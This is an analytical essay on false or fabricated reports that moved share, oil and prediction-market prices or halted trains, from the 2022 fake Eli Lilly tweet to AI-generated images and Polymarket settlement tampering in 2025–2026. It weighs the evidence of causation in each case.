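On 10 November 2022, a Twitter account with the name and logo of the drug maker Eli Lilly announced that insulin was now free. The account had a blue check mark. Twitter had previously reserved these marks for accounts it judged active, notable and authentic, according to *Account Verification on Social Media* (2023). Shortly before the tweet, the company had begun selling them for $8 a month without checking who the buyers were, but many readers still took the mark as proof of identity.

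The available dates and prices give good reason to doubt the well-known claim that the tweet wiped billions of dollars off Lilly's market value. An article by Mendoza (2022), headlined "A fake Eli Lilly tweet drove its stock down", reported that the price plunged on Friday. But Fortune (2022) wrote that it wasn't entirely clear how much of the fall was due to the tweet, and *Account Verification on Social Media* calls the causal link difficult to establish.

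The biggest problem with blaming the tweet for the fall in Lilly's shares is timing. The tweet appeared at 1:36 p.m. on Thursday, according to 340B Report's *Fake Lilly Twitter Account Tweets "Insulin Is Free Now"*. US stock exchanges close at 4 p.m., so traders had almost two and a half hours to react that day. Lilly disowned the message late in the afternoon, and Twitter removed the account about eight hours after the tweet, at around 9:30 p.m. If the fall came on Friday, traders held their shares while the tweet was visible and sold after Lilly had disowned it.

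*340B Report*, which covers US drug pricing, offers the main evidence for a quicker response. It says that Lilly's shares fell from about $360 to $346, or 3.9 percent, within 20 minutes of the tweet. But it attributes the prices to Google without dating them, and it dates the tweet to Thursday in the text and Friday in the picture caption. It may therefore have matched a Friday price fall with a Thursday tweet. If the fall did follow within 20 minutes on Thursday, the case that the tweet caused it would be much stronger.

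Lilly's recovery also looks too slow for a false-news shock. Vinci's shares regained most of their losses within minutes of the correction, and so did the US market in 2013. By midday on Monday, more than three days after the company's apology, Lilly's shares had regained only $9 of the $14 they had lost, reaching $355.

Shares in Sanofi and Novo Nordisk, which also make insulin, fell and recovered alongside Lilly's. Traders might have feared that free insulin from Lilly would force its rivals to cut their prices, but something else that affected all three companies would produce the same pattern. The cause was not a general fall in share prices, because the S&P 500 rose 0.9 percent on Friday and the Nasdaq, which has more technology companies, rose twice as much, according to MyNorthwest's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/11/2022* (2022). Investors who sold drug makers to buy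 technology shares could have caused both movements.

The tweet might have had an effect without anyone believing it. It set off a public argument about the price of insulin, and investors may have worried that politicians would force insulin prices down. That would explain why the fall in share prices was delayed, also hit Lilly's rivals, and did not reverse when Lilly disowned the tweet. It would also make this a different kind of event, because share prices would have responded to real public anger rather than a false belief about Lilly.

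Minute-by-minute prices for Thursday afternoon would largely settle whether the tweet moved Lilly's share price. An investigator could compare insulin makers with drug companies that sell no insulin, starting at 1:36 p.m. An immediate fall confined to insulin makers would point to the tweet. If all drug makers fell together on Friday, the tweet probably had little to do with it. Without that evidence, a list of false-news shocks should record that the impersonation of Lilly is proven but its effect on the share price is not. The same caution applies to Lockheed Martin. Fortune reported that its shares also fell after a fake account with a purchased check mark said the company was halting some weapons sales.

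Readers could identify the fake Eli Lilly account by its handle, the unique name that follows the @ sign. The fake used @EliLillyandCo, while the company's real account was @LillyPad. But the fake handle looks more official than the real one, so this check works only for readers who get the correct handle from elsewhere, such as Lilly's website.

### When the company's denial is not enough

In July 2018, shares in Farmland Partners, a US company that buys farmland and rents it to farmers, fell by about 40 percent in a day. An anonymous author had published an article on the investment website Seeking Alpha alleging that the company was at risk of insolvency. The author had bet that the shares would fall. Farmland Partners disputed the article and sued. In a 2021 settlement, the author admitted that important claims in the article were false.

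Checking the source would not have caught this, because the author impersonated nobody and the article's stated source was correct. To test the article, a reader had to examine the company's loans, tenants and finances, which takes much longer than inspecting an email address.

Farmland Partners' denial also carried less weight than Vinci's or Walmart's. A company knows whether it issued a press release and has little reason to lie about it, so a short statement from its spokesman can settle the question. But a company in danger of insolvency has a strong reason to deny it, and investors would expect the same denial whether the article was true or false. The first official warning about the SEC's false post came after fifteen minutes, and Vinci's spokesman took five minutes to respond. A trader who waited that long would have avoided acting on either false report, but no practical delay would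 have settled the claims about Farmland Partners.

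## Fabricated images and headlines with no source

The hackers of the SEC's account and the forgers of the Vinci release needed somebody else's account or name to be believed. Share prices have also moved on claims that no authoritative source had made, such as those made with a picture of smoke in 2023 and a one-line headline in 2025.

### The Pentagon image of May 2023

On 22 May 2023, a fake photograph of black smoke beside a large building spread on social media with the claim that it showed an explosion near the Pentagon. Bloomberg's *Fake AI Photo of Pentagon Blast Went Viral, Tripped Stocks* (2023) called this possibly the first time an AI-generated image had moved the market. The picture first appeared on Facebook and then reached Twitter accounts with millions of followers. They included the Russian state network RT and the financial site ZeroHedge, according to The Standard's *Bogus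 photo of explosion at Pentagon jolts stocks*. NPR (2023) found that a fake Bloomberg News account with a check mark that anyone could buy had also shared it.

Bloomberg's name is useful to forgers because traders watch for it. In 2015, Twitter's shares rose more than 8 percent after a fake story in Bloomberg's format described a $31 billion takeover offer (Jones, 2025, *How a false headline about a tariff 'pause'*).

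The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3 percent just after 10 a.m. and quickly rebounded. The Express Tribune reported a smaller drop of 0.15 percent, and Snopes (2023) cited a fall of 0.26 percent in the four minutes after one prominent account's post, but warned that the picture only "may have" caused it. Share prices often move this much without a hoax. But US government bonds and gold, which investors tend to buy when they are frightened, rose at about the same time, according to AP's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market* (2023). The image is therefore a likely cause, though the evidence is weaker than for the Associated Press hoax of 2013, when the market fell further in just over two minutes than it usually moved in a day.

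The local fire department denied the report just before 10:30, according to Kertscher of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Kertscher wrote that local authorities had debunked the claim within 20 minutes, but AP reported that the image seemed to spread widely just after trading opened at 9:30, which would make the delay closer to an hour. The denial probably did not cause the recovery, because the Express Tribune reported that the S&P 500 was back above its starting level by 10:11.

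Some traders may have recognised the picture as a fake. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told AP that the grass and concrete merged, the fence was irregular, and the windows did not match photographs of the Pentagon. Nick Waters of the investigations group Bellingcat noticed that nobody else had posted pictures, videos or eyewitness accounts.

Waters's second clue, the lack of pictures from other witnesses, will stay useful for longer. Image generators have improved since 2023, so a new fake might contain no visible mistakes. But a real explosion beside the Pentagon would still have many witnesses, and a forger would have to invent them all. In the first minute, however, the lack of other pictures is weak evidence of a fake, because witnesses have had no time to post them.

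Commentators disagreed about how much automated trading contributed. Adam Kobeissi, who edits a markets newsletter, told AP that much of the movement came from programs that turn headlines into trades within milliseconds. *AI*, Pladson's article for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, quotes Nir Vulkan, a business economist at Oxford, who was more sceptical. He argued that very fast programs trade with relatively little money, and that most hedge funds use slower ones that would not react sharply to such a brief move.

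Vulkan's argument is a better explanation of why the fall was brief than of who started it. Modest selling can push a price down for a few minutes if it uses up the nearest bids. Neither commentator cited trading records that would settle the matter. If programs did react, it may have been to the words rather than the picture, since RT's tweet reported an explosion in plain text.

### The tariff headline, minute by minute

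The false tariff headline of 7 April 2025 moved prices much further, though it involved no picture or hijacked account. The times below are in New York time and come from CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025), Czopek's *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied* (2025), and Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation.

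| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 8:30 | Asked on Fox News about a 90-day pause, Kevin Hassett answers that the president will decide |
| 10:08 | The S&P 500 begins a ten-minute rise worth $2.4 trillion |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with about 700 followers, posts the headline |
| 10:12 | The X account T3 Live posts it, and traders cheer at the New York Stock Exchange |
| 10:13 | The "Walter Bloomberg" account posts it |
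| 10:14 | The news site ForexLive warns that the source is unclear |
| 10:15 | A CNBC anchor reads the headline on air |
| By 10:18 | CNBC shows it in a banner, and the S&P 500 stops rising |
| 10:19 or 10:20 | Reuters publishes it, citing CNBC |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House calls it "fake news" |
| By 10:38 | A White House account on X also denies it |
| 10:41 | The S&P 500 has lost $2.5 trillion since 10:18 |
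| 12:28 | Reuters formally withdraws its original alert |

Reuters could not have caused the rise, because its headline appeared after the peak. CNBC could have contributed only to the last few minutes. The person behind the Walter Bloomberg account told the Journal that the market had risen 4.5 percent before the account posted.

The rise also ended about 15 minutes before the first reported denial. By then, ForexLive had questioned the headline, and CNBC's reporters were telling viewers that the White House had not confirmed it. According to *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause* (Roberts, 2025), a real Bloomberg journalist and others on X asked where the headline came from, and other users replied with a clip of the Fox News interview. As with the Pentagon image, some traders probably stopped believing the claim before any official rejected it. The White House denial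 came an hour after the Walter Bloomberg post according to Roberts, but about 20 minutes after it according to the other sources.

The interview clip was better evidence against the headline than the White House denial. Governments often deny policies they are considering, so a trader could reasonably have doubted the statement that no pause was planned. On 9 April, President Trump did announce a 90-day delay to some tariffs for every country except China. But the headline attributed particular words to Hassett, and anyone who watched the interview could see that he had not said them.

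### How large was the rise?

Press reports put the rise at 3.4 percent, "over 7%" and "as much as 8%". Most of the disagreement comes from the starting point. The S&P 500 opened 4.7 percent lower, then climbed to 3.4 percent above the previous Friday's close. If Friday's close is 100, the index went from 95.3 to 103.4, and

103.4 / 95.3 ≈ 1.085,

a rise of 8.5 percent from the low. Adding 4.7 and 3.4 gives 8.1 percentage points, which is close to the figure of 8 percent in Mediaite's *Viral X Post Falsely Claiming Trump May Back Down on Tariffs*. Roberts's "over 7%" may start from a level slightly above the low.

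Even 8.5 percent overstates the headline's effect, because share prices were already recovering from their early lows when the surge began, according to CNN. The $2.4 trillion figure is a better measure because it covers only the ten minutes from 10:08. That gain was still only on paper, as was the $136 billion loss in 2013.

### Circular sourcing

The headline gained credibility through circular sourcing, in which reports seem to confirm one another but each relies on the others. In this case, the market rose on the headline, and the rise was then taken as evidence that the headline was true. The person behind the Walter Bloomberg account found nothing on the main news wires but traced the story to T3 Live's post. "Given the market movement (+4.5%), I deemed the headline reliable", the person told the Journal. The account then posted the headline to more than 800,000 followers, which gave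 them a reason to buy.

CNBC's anchors had also noticed the jump and were looking for an explanation, which the headline provided. They said on air that they were still looking for its source, but an employee who wrongly believed someone had confirmed the headline put it in the banner. Hammer Capital and Walter Bloomberg both later named Reuters as a source, although Reuters had published several minutes after both of them. The citations therefore led from Reuters to CNBC, then to X, and back to Reuters.

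A price rise supports a headline only if prices would probably not have risen had the headline been false. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a headline is true, and that prices would jump 90 percent of the time if it were. If the trader assumes that a false headline would be followed by a jump only 5 percent of the time, then seeing one raises the chance that the headline is true to

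0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 82 percent.

But a false headline that other people believe also makes prices jump. If it does so 80 percent of the time, the same calculation gives only 22 percent, barely more than the trader started with. The numbers are invented, but Walter Bloomberg described the same mistake.

On 7 April this mistake was especially easy to make, because prices began to climb before the first visible posts, which could have looked like buying by people with inside knowledge. Hammer Capital said that trading desks had been sending the headline around since 10:09. A screenshot of a supposed Goldman Sachs note containing the headline also circulated, but NBC News reported that the bank had searched its emails and found no evidence that the note was authentic. The person behind Hammer Capital said they had traded on the swing, but NBC News could not establish that they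 had invented the headline.

An investigator can untangle such a circle by putting the reports in chronological order and checking what each one added. The reports between 10:11 and 10:20 added nothing from Hassett or the White House. Jane Kirtley, who teaches media ethics at the University of Minnesota, told Czopek that the "missing piece" was a White House response before publication. Rules requiring independent confirmation serve the same purpose for a trading firm, as long as the firm does not count the price as a second source.

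### Oil prices and official claims during the Iran war

In 2026 the best-documented shocks came from official accounts and state media. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried nearly a fifth of the world's oil, almost stopped. Oil prices then depended heavily on whether tankers could get through, so a single sentence about one ship could move prices.

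On 10 March, the X account of the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, claimed that the US Navy had "successfully escorted an oil tanker" through the strait. The account was genuine, but no escort had taken place. The post was deleted within minutes, and the White House denied the claim that afternoon. An Energy Department spokesperson blamed staff who had "incorrectly captioned" a video, according to AFP's *White House says US Navy has not escorted tanker* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards also denied the claim. The White House's denial was strong evidence because it had good reason to want the claim to be true.

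The price of West Texas Intermediate (WTI), the main US crude oil, fell by as much as 19 percent that day, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House*. Argus Media's *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (2026) reported a fall of 14 percent, and Bloomberg's *Oil drops 12% as uncertainty surrounds Strait of Hormuz tanker traffic* (2026) reported 12 percent. The figures differ because they use prices from different times of day. Oninvest's *WTI crude oil down 19%, Brent below $82* gives the day's low as $76.73 a barrel. Argus used the price at 1:40 p.m., about $81, and Bloomberg used the closing price of just over $83. All three falls imply that Monday's closing price was between $94 and $95.

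None of them measures the effect of the post alone. Bloomberg reported that oil was already falling before the post appeared, because the G7 group of large economies had asked for plans to release emergency stocks. WTI regained about 8 percent between the low and the close. That recovery roughly indicates how much of the fall came from the false claim, but it also reflects any other news that afternoon.

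A post may be deleted even if it is true. Staff might remove a true statement, for example, because it revealed a military operation too early. On 23 March, President Trump posted on Truth Social that the United States and Iran had held "very good and productive conversations". The post briefly disappeared, then returned with a spelling mistake corrected, according to Business Today's *Crude's wild hour* (2026). A program that treated every deletion as a retraction would have been wrong about this post, although it would have been right about the one deleted on 10 March.

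The March talks are also hard to classify. Brent crude, the international benchmark, fell from about $113 to $98 a barrel after Trump's post, then rose to about $105 when Iran denied that any talks had taken place. Iran's denial did not establish that the post was false. Trump had also announced a five-day delay to strikes on Iranian power plants, a real decision that was a reason for oil to stay cheaper whether or not the talks had happened.

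Iranian media also published false claims. On 4 May, the news agency Fars, which has links to the Revolutionary Guards, reported that two missiles had hit a US warship near the strait. Brent jumped by more than 5 percent, to $113.78, according to IBTimes UK's *Oil Prices Spike 5% After Iran Claims Missile Strike on US Vessel*. The US military said none of its ships had been struck, and by mid-afternoon in London Brent was only about 2.5 percent above its earlier level. Iranian state media, which were not independent of the Guards, repeated the claim, as Long War Journal's *Iran claims strike on US warship* (2026) reported.

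A complete recovery would have been surprising, because part of the story was true. The reported hit was false, but the US commander later confirmed that Iran had attacked American military and commercial ships with cruise missiles, drones and small boats. Attributing the whole 5 percent to the false claim would therefore include some of the effect of genuine news.

Later that month, Iranian state television reported a draft agreement to reopen the strait. WTI dipped below $90, then recovered slightly after a White House official called the report "a complete fabrication". At 11:05 a.m. in New York it was still down 3.4 percent, according to BOL News' *U.S. oil falls 3% amid hopes that Hormuz traffic will be restored*. Some traders may have trusted Iranian television over the White House or had other reasons to expect a deal.

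In each of these cases, the message came from the account or outlet that appeared to have issued it, so a check for hijacking or impersonation would have found nothing wrong. For the escort post, the useful safeguard was inside the Energy Department. Bloomberg's *Wright Says He Takes ‘Full Ownership’ for Erroneous Tanker Post* (2026) reported that Wright took "full ownership" of the mistake and promised to review the department's posts personally.

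### AI-made videos and missing price moves

On Sunday 30 August 2026, Trump posted a video of explosions with the message "Kharg Island being blown to smithereens!!!" The Kharg terminal handled 90 percent of Iran's oil exports before the war. Reuters used detection software and concluded that the video was probably synthetic, but could not tell at first whether the post was a threat or an attack was under way (Stewart and Lawder, 2026, *Trump posts AI video of Iran's Kharg in 'smithereens'*). Al-Monitor (2026) later reported that the footage was AI-generated and no such attack took place.

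The video was synthetic, but a president could use such a video to illustrate a real attack, so traders still needed evidence from Kharg Island itself. Several hours later, Reuters had found no sign of an attack, and Iran called the post "laughable".

Fortune (2026) reported that Brent rose back above $90 the next day, but there is no good way to isolate the video's effect. The United States had just struck rocket launchers on another Iranian island, Iran had attacked bases in Jordan, and a tanker had hit mines. Any of these could have raised the price.

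By then, traders also seemed to pay less attention to Trump's posts. Axios' *Oil markets are tuning out Trump's "truths"* (2026) examined 269 Truth Social posts about Iran or the strait between 28 February and 19 August. The oil price moved by an average of 0.73 percent in the five minutes after a post, compared with 0.2 percent in a typical five minutes. The effect shrank over the period. The oil analyst Ben Cahill told Axios that traders had overreacted to many posts early in the war, when they had little other information, but had since tuned them out because the posts did not reflect what was happening on the ground.

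The average of 0.73 percent in the Axios comparison probably overstates the effect of the posts themselves. When a post appeared while the market was closed, Axios measured the first five minutes after it reopened, when prices often move more than usual because traders are responding to everything that happened in the meantime. The posts were also a mix of true, false and disputed claims, so the average does not show how much a false one moves the price.

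AI fakes were common during the war. According to the EBU's *AI on the frontlines*, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify said on 4 March that the war might already have broken the record for viral AI-generated images and videos in a conflict. Evidence that the fakes moved prices is much harder to find. ORF Middle East (2026), a think tank, asserts that fabricated content influenced "market behaviour" before anyone exposed it. Its table of incidents lists how people detected each fake and how long that took, often two or three days, but doesn't include price changes.

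Hilotin's *When fake news meets oil markets* argues that a fabricated attack would need to seem credible only long enough for traders and algorithms to react. That is plausible, given what a mistaken caption did in March. But the article features a company that sells verification software, and its clearest example of a market shock is the 2013 Associated Press hoax, which did not require AI.

No AI-made fake is known to have caused a large move in oil prices during the war, but smaller effects could easily have gone unnoticed. A fake that moved oil by 0.3 percent, as the Pentagon image apparently moved shares, would barely stand out from the typical five-minute change of 0.2 percent.

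Viral writing can also unsettle investors without making a false claim. In February 2026, share prices fell after Citrini Research published an essay about AI causing mass unemployment by 2028. Citrini presented it as a scenario, not a prediction, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *People are getting fake news on their phones*. Checking whether the events had happened would not have helped, because they were set in the future.

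### The incidents compared

The table covers the main incidents so far, but leaves out the disputed reports of talks and a draft agreement with Iran. Times to denial start at the first known publication unless otherwise noted. AI played a known or probable part in three incidents. Of these, only the Pentagon image probably caused a documented price move.

| Incident | What was false | Size of move | Minutes to denial | AI used? |
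|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, April 2013 | Explosions at the White House | S&P 500 down 0.9% | 2 | No |
| Vinci, November 2016 | Accounting irregularities and a dismissal | Shares down 18% | 4 from the first headline | None known |
| Farmland Partners, July 2018 | Important claims about the company's finances | Shares down about 40% in a day | Company's denial did not settle it | None known |
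| Litecoin, September 2021 | Partnership with Walmart | Litecoin up 34% | Same day | None known |
| Eli Lilly, November 2022 | Free insulin | Effect unproven | A few hours | None known |
| Pentagon, May 2023 | Image of an explosion | S&P 500 down about 0.3% | Roughly 20 to 60 | Probably |
| Soda ash, November 2023 | Boiler failure and earthquake damage | Effect unproven | Regulator's penalty came in 2026 | Yes |
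| SEC account, January 2024 | Approval of bitcoin funds | Bitcoin up 2.7% | 15 | None known |
| Tariff pause, April 2025 | Statement attributed to Hassett | S&P 500 up by at most 8.5% | 22 | None known |
| Tanker escort, March 2026 | Navy escort through Hormuz | WTI down 19% at the low, including earlier falls | Deleted within minutes, denied that afternoon | None known |
| US warship, May 2026 | Missile hits on the ship | Brent up 5%, partly on real attacks | Same day | None known |
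| Kharg Island, August 2026 | Video of the terminal's destruction | Effect cannot be isolated | Several hours or more | Yes |

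## Railways, bank deposits and prediction markets

Railway controllers, bank customers and betting sites, like share and commodity traders, sometimes act on false reports before anyone knows they are false. The consequences of a mistake differ greatly between these settings, so a rule that works well in one can be wrong for another.

### The Lancaster bridge picture

On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire, in north-west England. A picture then spread on social media that appeared to show major damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, learned of the picture at 00:30 and immediately stopped all trains over the bridge (Misbar, *Trains Halted After AI-Generated Image Falsely Shows U.K. Bridge Collapse*, 2025). Engineers inspected the bridge and found it intact, and the line had fully reopened by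 02:00 (PetaPixel, *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services*, 2025). The stop lasted about an hour and a half and delayed 32 passenger and freight trains (1News, *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge*, 2025). The picture was probably made with AI, but its origin was still unverified two weeks later (law firm CMS, *When a fake photo stops the trains*, 2025).

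The rail minister, Lord Hendy, told Parliament that Network Rail had treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from the public (Parallel Parliament, *Railways*, 2025). He said that in such cases staff slow or stop trains and send someone to look, while checking information from drivers, cameras and sensors on the structure. Misbar wrote that Network Rail had fallen for a hoax, but under this procedure staff did not have to believe the picture to stop the trains.

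Stopping the trains was the right decision given what Network Rail knew at 00:30. The earthquake was real, and a train could have reached the bridge before an engineer did. Suppose, for illustration, that closing the line costs £50,000 in delays and an accident would cost £50 million. Closing it is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an accident is above 1 in 1,000, so a controller can think a picture is almost certainly fake and still be right to stop the trains.

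Ten years earlier, Network Rail had made the opposite mistake at Lamington Viaduct in Scotland. On the morning of 31 December 2015, after a severe storm, a driver reported a track defect there. Controllers told trains to cross slowly while a maintenance team went to look, according to the rail regulator, ORR (2020). The team found "no significant track defects", so trains returned to normal speed. A passenger train then crossed at about 110 miles an hour, and the team saw the track move. Floodwater had washed away the riverbed beneath one of the piers.

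Nobody was hurt, but ORR said a derailment could have killed several people. The viaduct stayed closed for about seven weeks, and a court later fined Network Rail £10,000. The first response to the driver's report was cautious. The dangerous decision was to lift the speed limit after inspecting the track, when the damage was in the foundations. A controller who stops trains because of a report therefore needs evidence about the particular danger before restarting them.

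If a railway stops trains on any plausible report, anyone with an image editor can stop them. The Lancaster hoax caused little disruption partly because it happened at night, when the line carries mostly freight and sleeper trains. A rail expert told the BBC that sleepers run slowly enough to make up lost time. The same picture would have delayed many more people during the morning rush.

Frequent hoaxes would also make each new picture less likely to show real damage. The chance of an accident could then fall below the level that justifies closing the line, and the operator might ignore a genuine warning. Faster checks are the best protection against this. If staff can check the bridge in two minutes using a camera with a clear view of it, stopping trains causes little delay and remains worthwhile even when most reports are false.

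### Rumours and bank runs

A bank lends out or invests most of the money its customers deposit, so it cannot repay everyone at once. Customers who expect others to withdraw have a reason to withdraw first, even if they doubt the rumour that set off the withdrawals. A false report that a bank is failing can therefore come true. The fake announcement of a partnership between Walmart and Litecoin could not have come true this way, because buying Litecoin would not have created a partnership.

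Online banking leaves little time to correct a rumour. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025). That run is not evidence that a fabrication can start one, because the bank had real losses on its bonds and most of its deposits were too large for US deposit insurance to cover in full.

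For the study in the Cyprus Mail headline, two British firms, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper Communications, used AI to create false headlines, fake websites and social media posts suggesting that customers' money was unsafe, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025). The firms showed this material to people in the UK and asked whether they would move their money. Tech Monitor reported that, of 500 respondents, 33.6 percent said they were extremely likely to do so and 27.2 percent somewhat likely.

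These answers are intentions, and the firms needed further assumptions to turn them into withdrawals. They projected that 1,000 advertisements would lead at least 405 people to move their money. At the average UK balance of £8,267, that comes to

405 × £8,267 ≈ £3.3 million,

or £10.7 million if people also shared the rumour. In the survey, 608 people in every 1,000 said they were likely to act, so the projection amounts to assuming that each advertisement reaches one person and that two-thirds of those who say they would move their money really do. It also assumes that they move the whole average balance.

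The study claims that £10 of advertising could move up to £1 million. That is the average balance of about 121 people, so each pound spent would have to lead about twelve customers to empty their accounts. This seems very optimistic for an attacker. Survey respondents saw the material and answered questions about it, whereas most people scroll past advertisements. Customers deciding whether to move real money could also check the news, ask their bank or remember that their deposits are insured. UK deposit insurance then covered up to £85,000 per customer at each bank, about ten times the average balance.

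The projected sums are also small for a bank. In one day, Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew about 3,000 times the study's £10.7 million. To threaten a large bank, a rumour would have to spread far beyond the people who saw the advertisements, or frighten companies with large uninsured balances. The survey doesn't test either possibility. The OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) classifies the study as evidence of a hazard, not an incident, because no run took place.

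In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 economies, warned that malicious users of generative AI could spread disinformation that causes flash crashes and bank runs. Woody Malouf, head of financial crime at the London financial company Revolut, called such an event unlikely but possible.

A bank's denial of a false rumour about itself carries little weight because a bank in trouble would say the same thing. Farmland Partners' denial in 2018 had the same problem. A public denial may also bring the rumour to customers who had not seen it. The study recommends that banks monitor social media and withdrawals together, which would help them decide when to respond. A bank can wait if a rumour is spreading but withdrawals are normal, but it has to respond quickly if withdrawals rise among customers who have probably seen the rumour.

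### Settling a bet from one map

On a prediction market, people trade contracts on future events. A contract typically pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents roughly means that traders see a 30 percent chance. Planted news can move the price by misleading traders or their forecasting programs. An attacker can also target the source used to settle the contract, and then win without changing anyone's mind about the event.

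In November 2025, traders on Polymarket, one of the largest of these sites, were betting on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine. The contract paid out if a map published by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington, showed any part of a particular road junction in red by 11:59 p.m. New York time on 15 November, so it depended only indirectly on who held the town. These rules appear in Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15*.

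Someone at the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) edited its map of the war in Ukraine to show a Russian advance that had not happened. Polymarket paid the winners, and by the next morning the advance was gone from the map, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. Some traders stood to profit by up to 33,000 percent, which means they had paid as little as about 0.3 cents per contract.

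ISW (2025) confirmed that the edit was unauthorised and apologised, but did not mention betting. On 18 November it removed a researcher's name from its website. A source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired the researcher, but ISW did not confirm this. The timing strongly suggests that someone changed the map to win the bet, but no published evidence shows that the researcher placed a bet or took money from anyone who did.

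The time of the edit is also uncertain. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* says the map showed the capture just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, which was early morning in New York. ISW dates the edit to the night of 15–16 November, New York time. The two accounts would agree if 404 Media's source meant 10:48 p.m. in New York, which would put the edit about an hour before the deadline. The reported sums also differ. Struct lists $289,000 of trading on this contract, while Responsible Statecraft says users put $1.3 million into the market, perhaps counting contracts with other deadlines.

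The contract had safeguards, but they did not fit this problem. It named a second map, DeepStateMap, and then "a consensus of credible reporting" as fallbacks, but only if the earlier sources became unavailable, and ISW's map was available but wrong. Another clause excluded "temporary glitches or errors in the map", which arguably covered the edit, but somebody had to recognise the error before Polymarket paid. A further clause said that once Russia had captured the junction, losing it again would not count, so anyone who believed the map could treat the capture as final.

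The last trades on Struct's page valued a "Yes" contract at more than 99 cents. Traders were pricing what the map showed, regardless of what they believed about the junction. A few bought "No" contracts for a tenth of a cent, perhaps hoping that the error clause would make those contracts pay out.

Waiting until the next day would have exposed the edit and done almost no harm, because the winners had no urgent need for the money. ISW has since made such a rule easier to write by putting a note on the map while staff are editing and another when the day's changes are final. A contract could require the second note, although this would not stop an insider who could also post it. Requiring DeepStateMap to agree would be a stronger safeguard, since an attacker would have to corrupt two organisations. ISW told 404 Media that it objects to any use of its maps for betting.

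### Sensors, reporters and prices as targets

Some contracts rely on instruments instead of people. Polymarket settled bets on the daily high temperature in Paris using a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evening of 15 April 2026, the temperature reading there rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, while humidity fell sharply. A similar jump had occurred on 6 April. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and one trader made more than $21,000 on 15 April. The national forecaster, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a police complaint for suspected tampering.

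Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who runs the weather company HD Rain, was among those who noticed the odd readings. His company certifies parametric insurance, so he was watching the station closely and spotted the problem quickly. This type of insurance pays automatically when a measurement crosses a set level, without proof of loss, so a false reading can trigger a payment, as it can with the bet.

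Polymarket switched from the suspect station to one at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, but the bets still depended on a single sensor. Comparing the two stations would have been better, because a real change in the weather would normally affect both. Pilots and air traffic controllers also use these readings for take-offs and landings, so tampering with a sensor to win a bet could endanger people who have no part in the betting.

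People who stand to lose money because of a correct report may also try to have it changed. On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian of The Times of Israel reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh. People had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under Polymarket's rules an intercepted missile did not count. Fabian (2026) recounts in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* that people who had bet against a strike pressed for a correction saying that only fragments had fallen. One person circulated a forged email in which Fabian appeared to agree. Another sent death threats and spoke of losing $900,000.

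Fabian refused to change the report and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved. If Fabian had given in, the false correction would have come from a genuine source. Naming a source in advance makes a bet's rules clear, but it also tells dishonest bettors whom to bribe or threaten. Basing the decision on several independent reports gives them less reason to target any one of them.

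Later that month, Polymarket (2026) published stricter rules that bar from trading anyone with enough authority or influence to affect "the outcome of the underlying event". It is debatable whether this covers a map editor, who can change the map but not the battle, though Polymarket also prohibits fraud and manipulation in general. A rule about who may trade also does little to stop someone who accepts a bribe and never places a bet.

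Even an accurate source can be a poor basis for settlement if traders can briefly move the price it reports. Heid (2026), in *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design*, reports that researchers at Stanford University and Singapore Management University studied about 16,000 five-minute Polymarket contracts on the price of bitcoin. They estimated that manipulation around settlement had shifted about $1.28 million, or only about $80 per contract, from ordinary traders to more sophisticated ones over two months. The researchers blamed the design of the contracts, not prediction markets in general. If a contract depends on the price at one instant, a trader can profit by moving the price at that instant. An average over a longer period would be more expensive to move.

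### Which actions can be undone

The table compares the main decisions, with a share sale included for reference.

| Action | Cost if the report is false | Cost of not acting if it is true | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop trains | Delays | Derailment and deaths | Yes, apart from the lost time |
| Move a deposit | A little trouble for the customer | Possible loss of uninsured money | Easily for the customer, but not always for the bank |
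| Pay out a bet at once | The wrong people get the money | Winners wait longer | Only if the site can recover the money |
| Sell shares | A loss if the price recovers | A loss as the price falls | Only by buying back at the new price |

Network Rail should stop trains even on weak evidence of danger, because a stop does little harm and the damage from a derailment can't be undone. Polymarket should wait for strong evidence before paying out, since a mistaken payment is hard to recover and a delay does little harm. It could still respond quickly to a suspicious change by suspending trading in the contract, which is easy to reverse.

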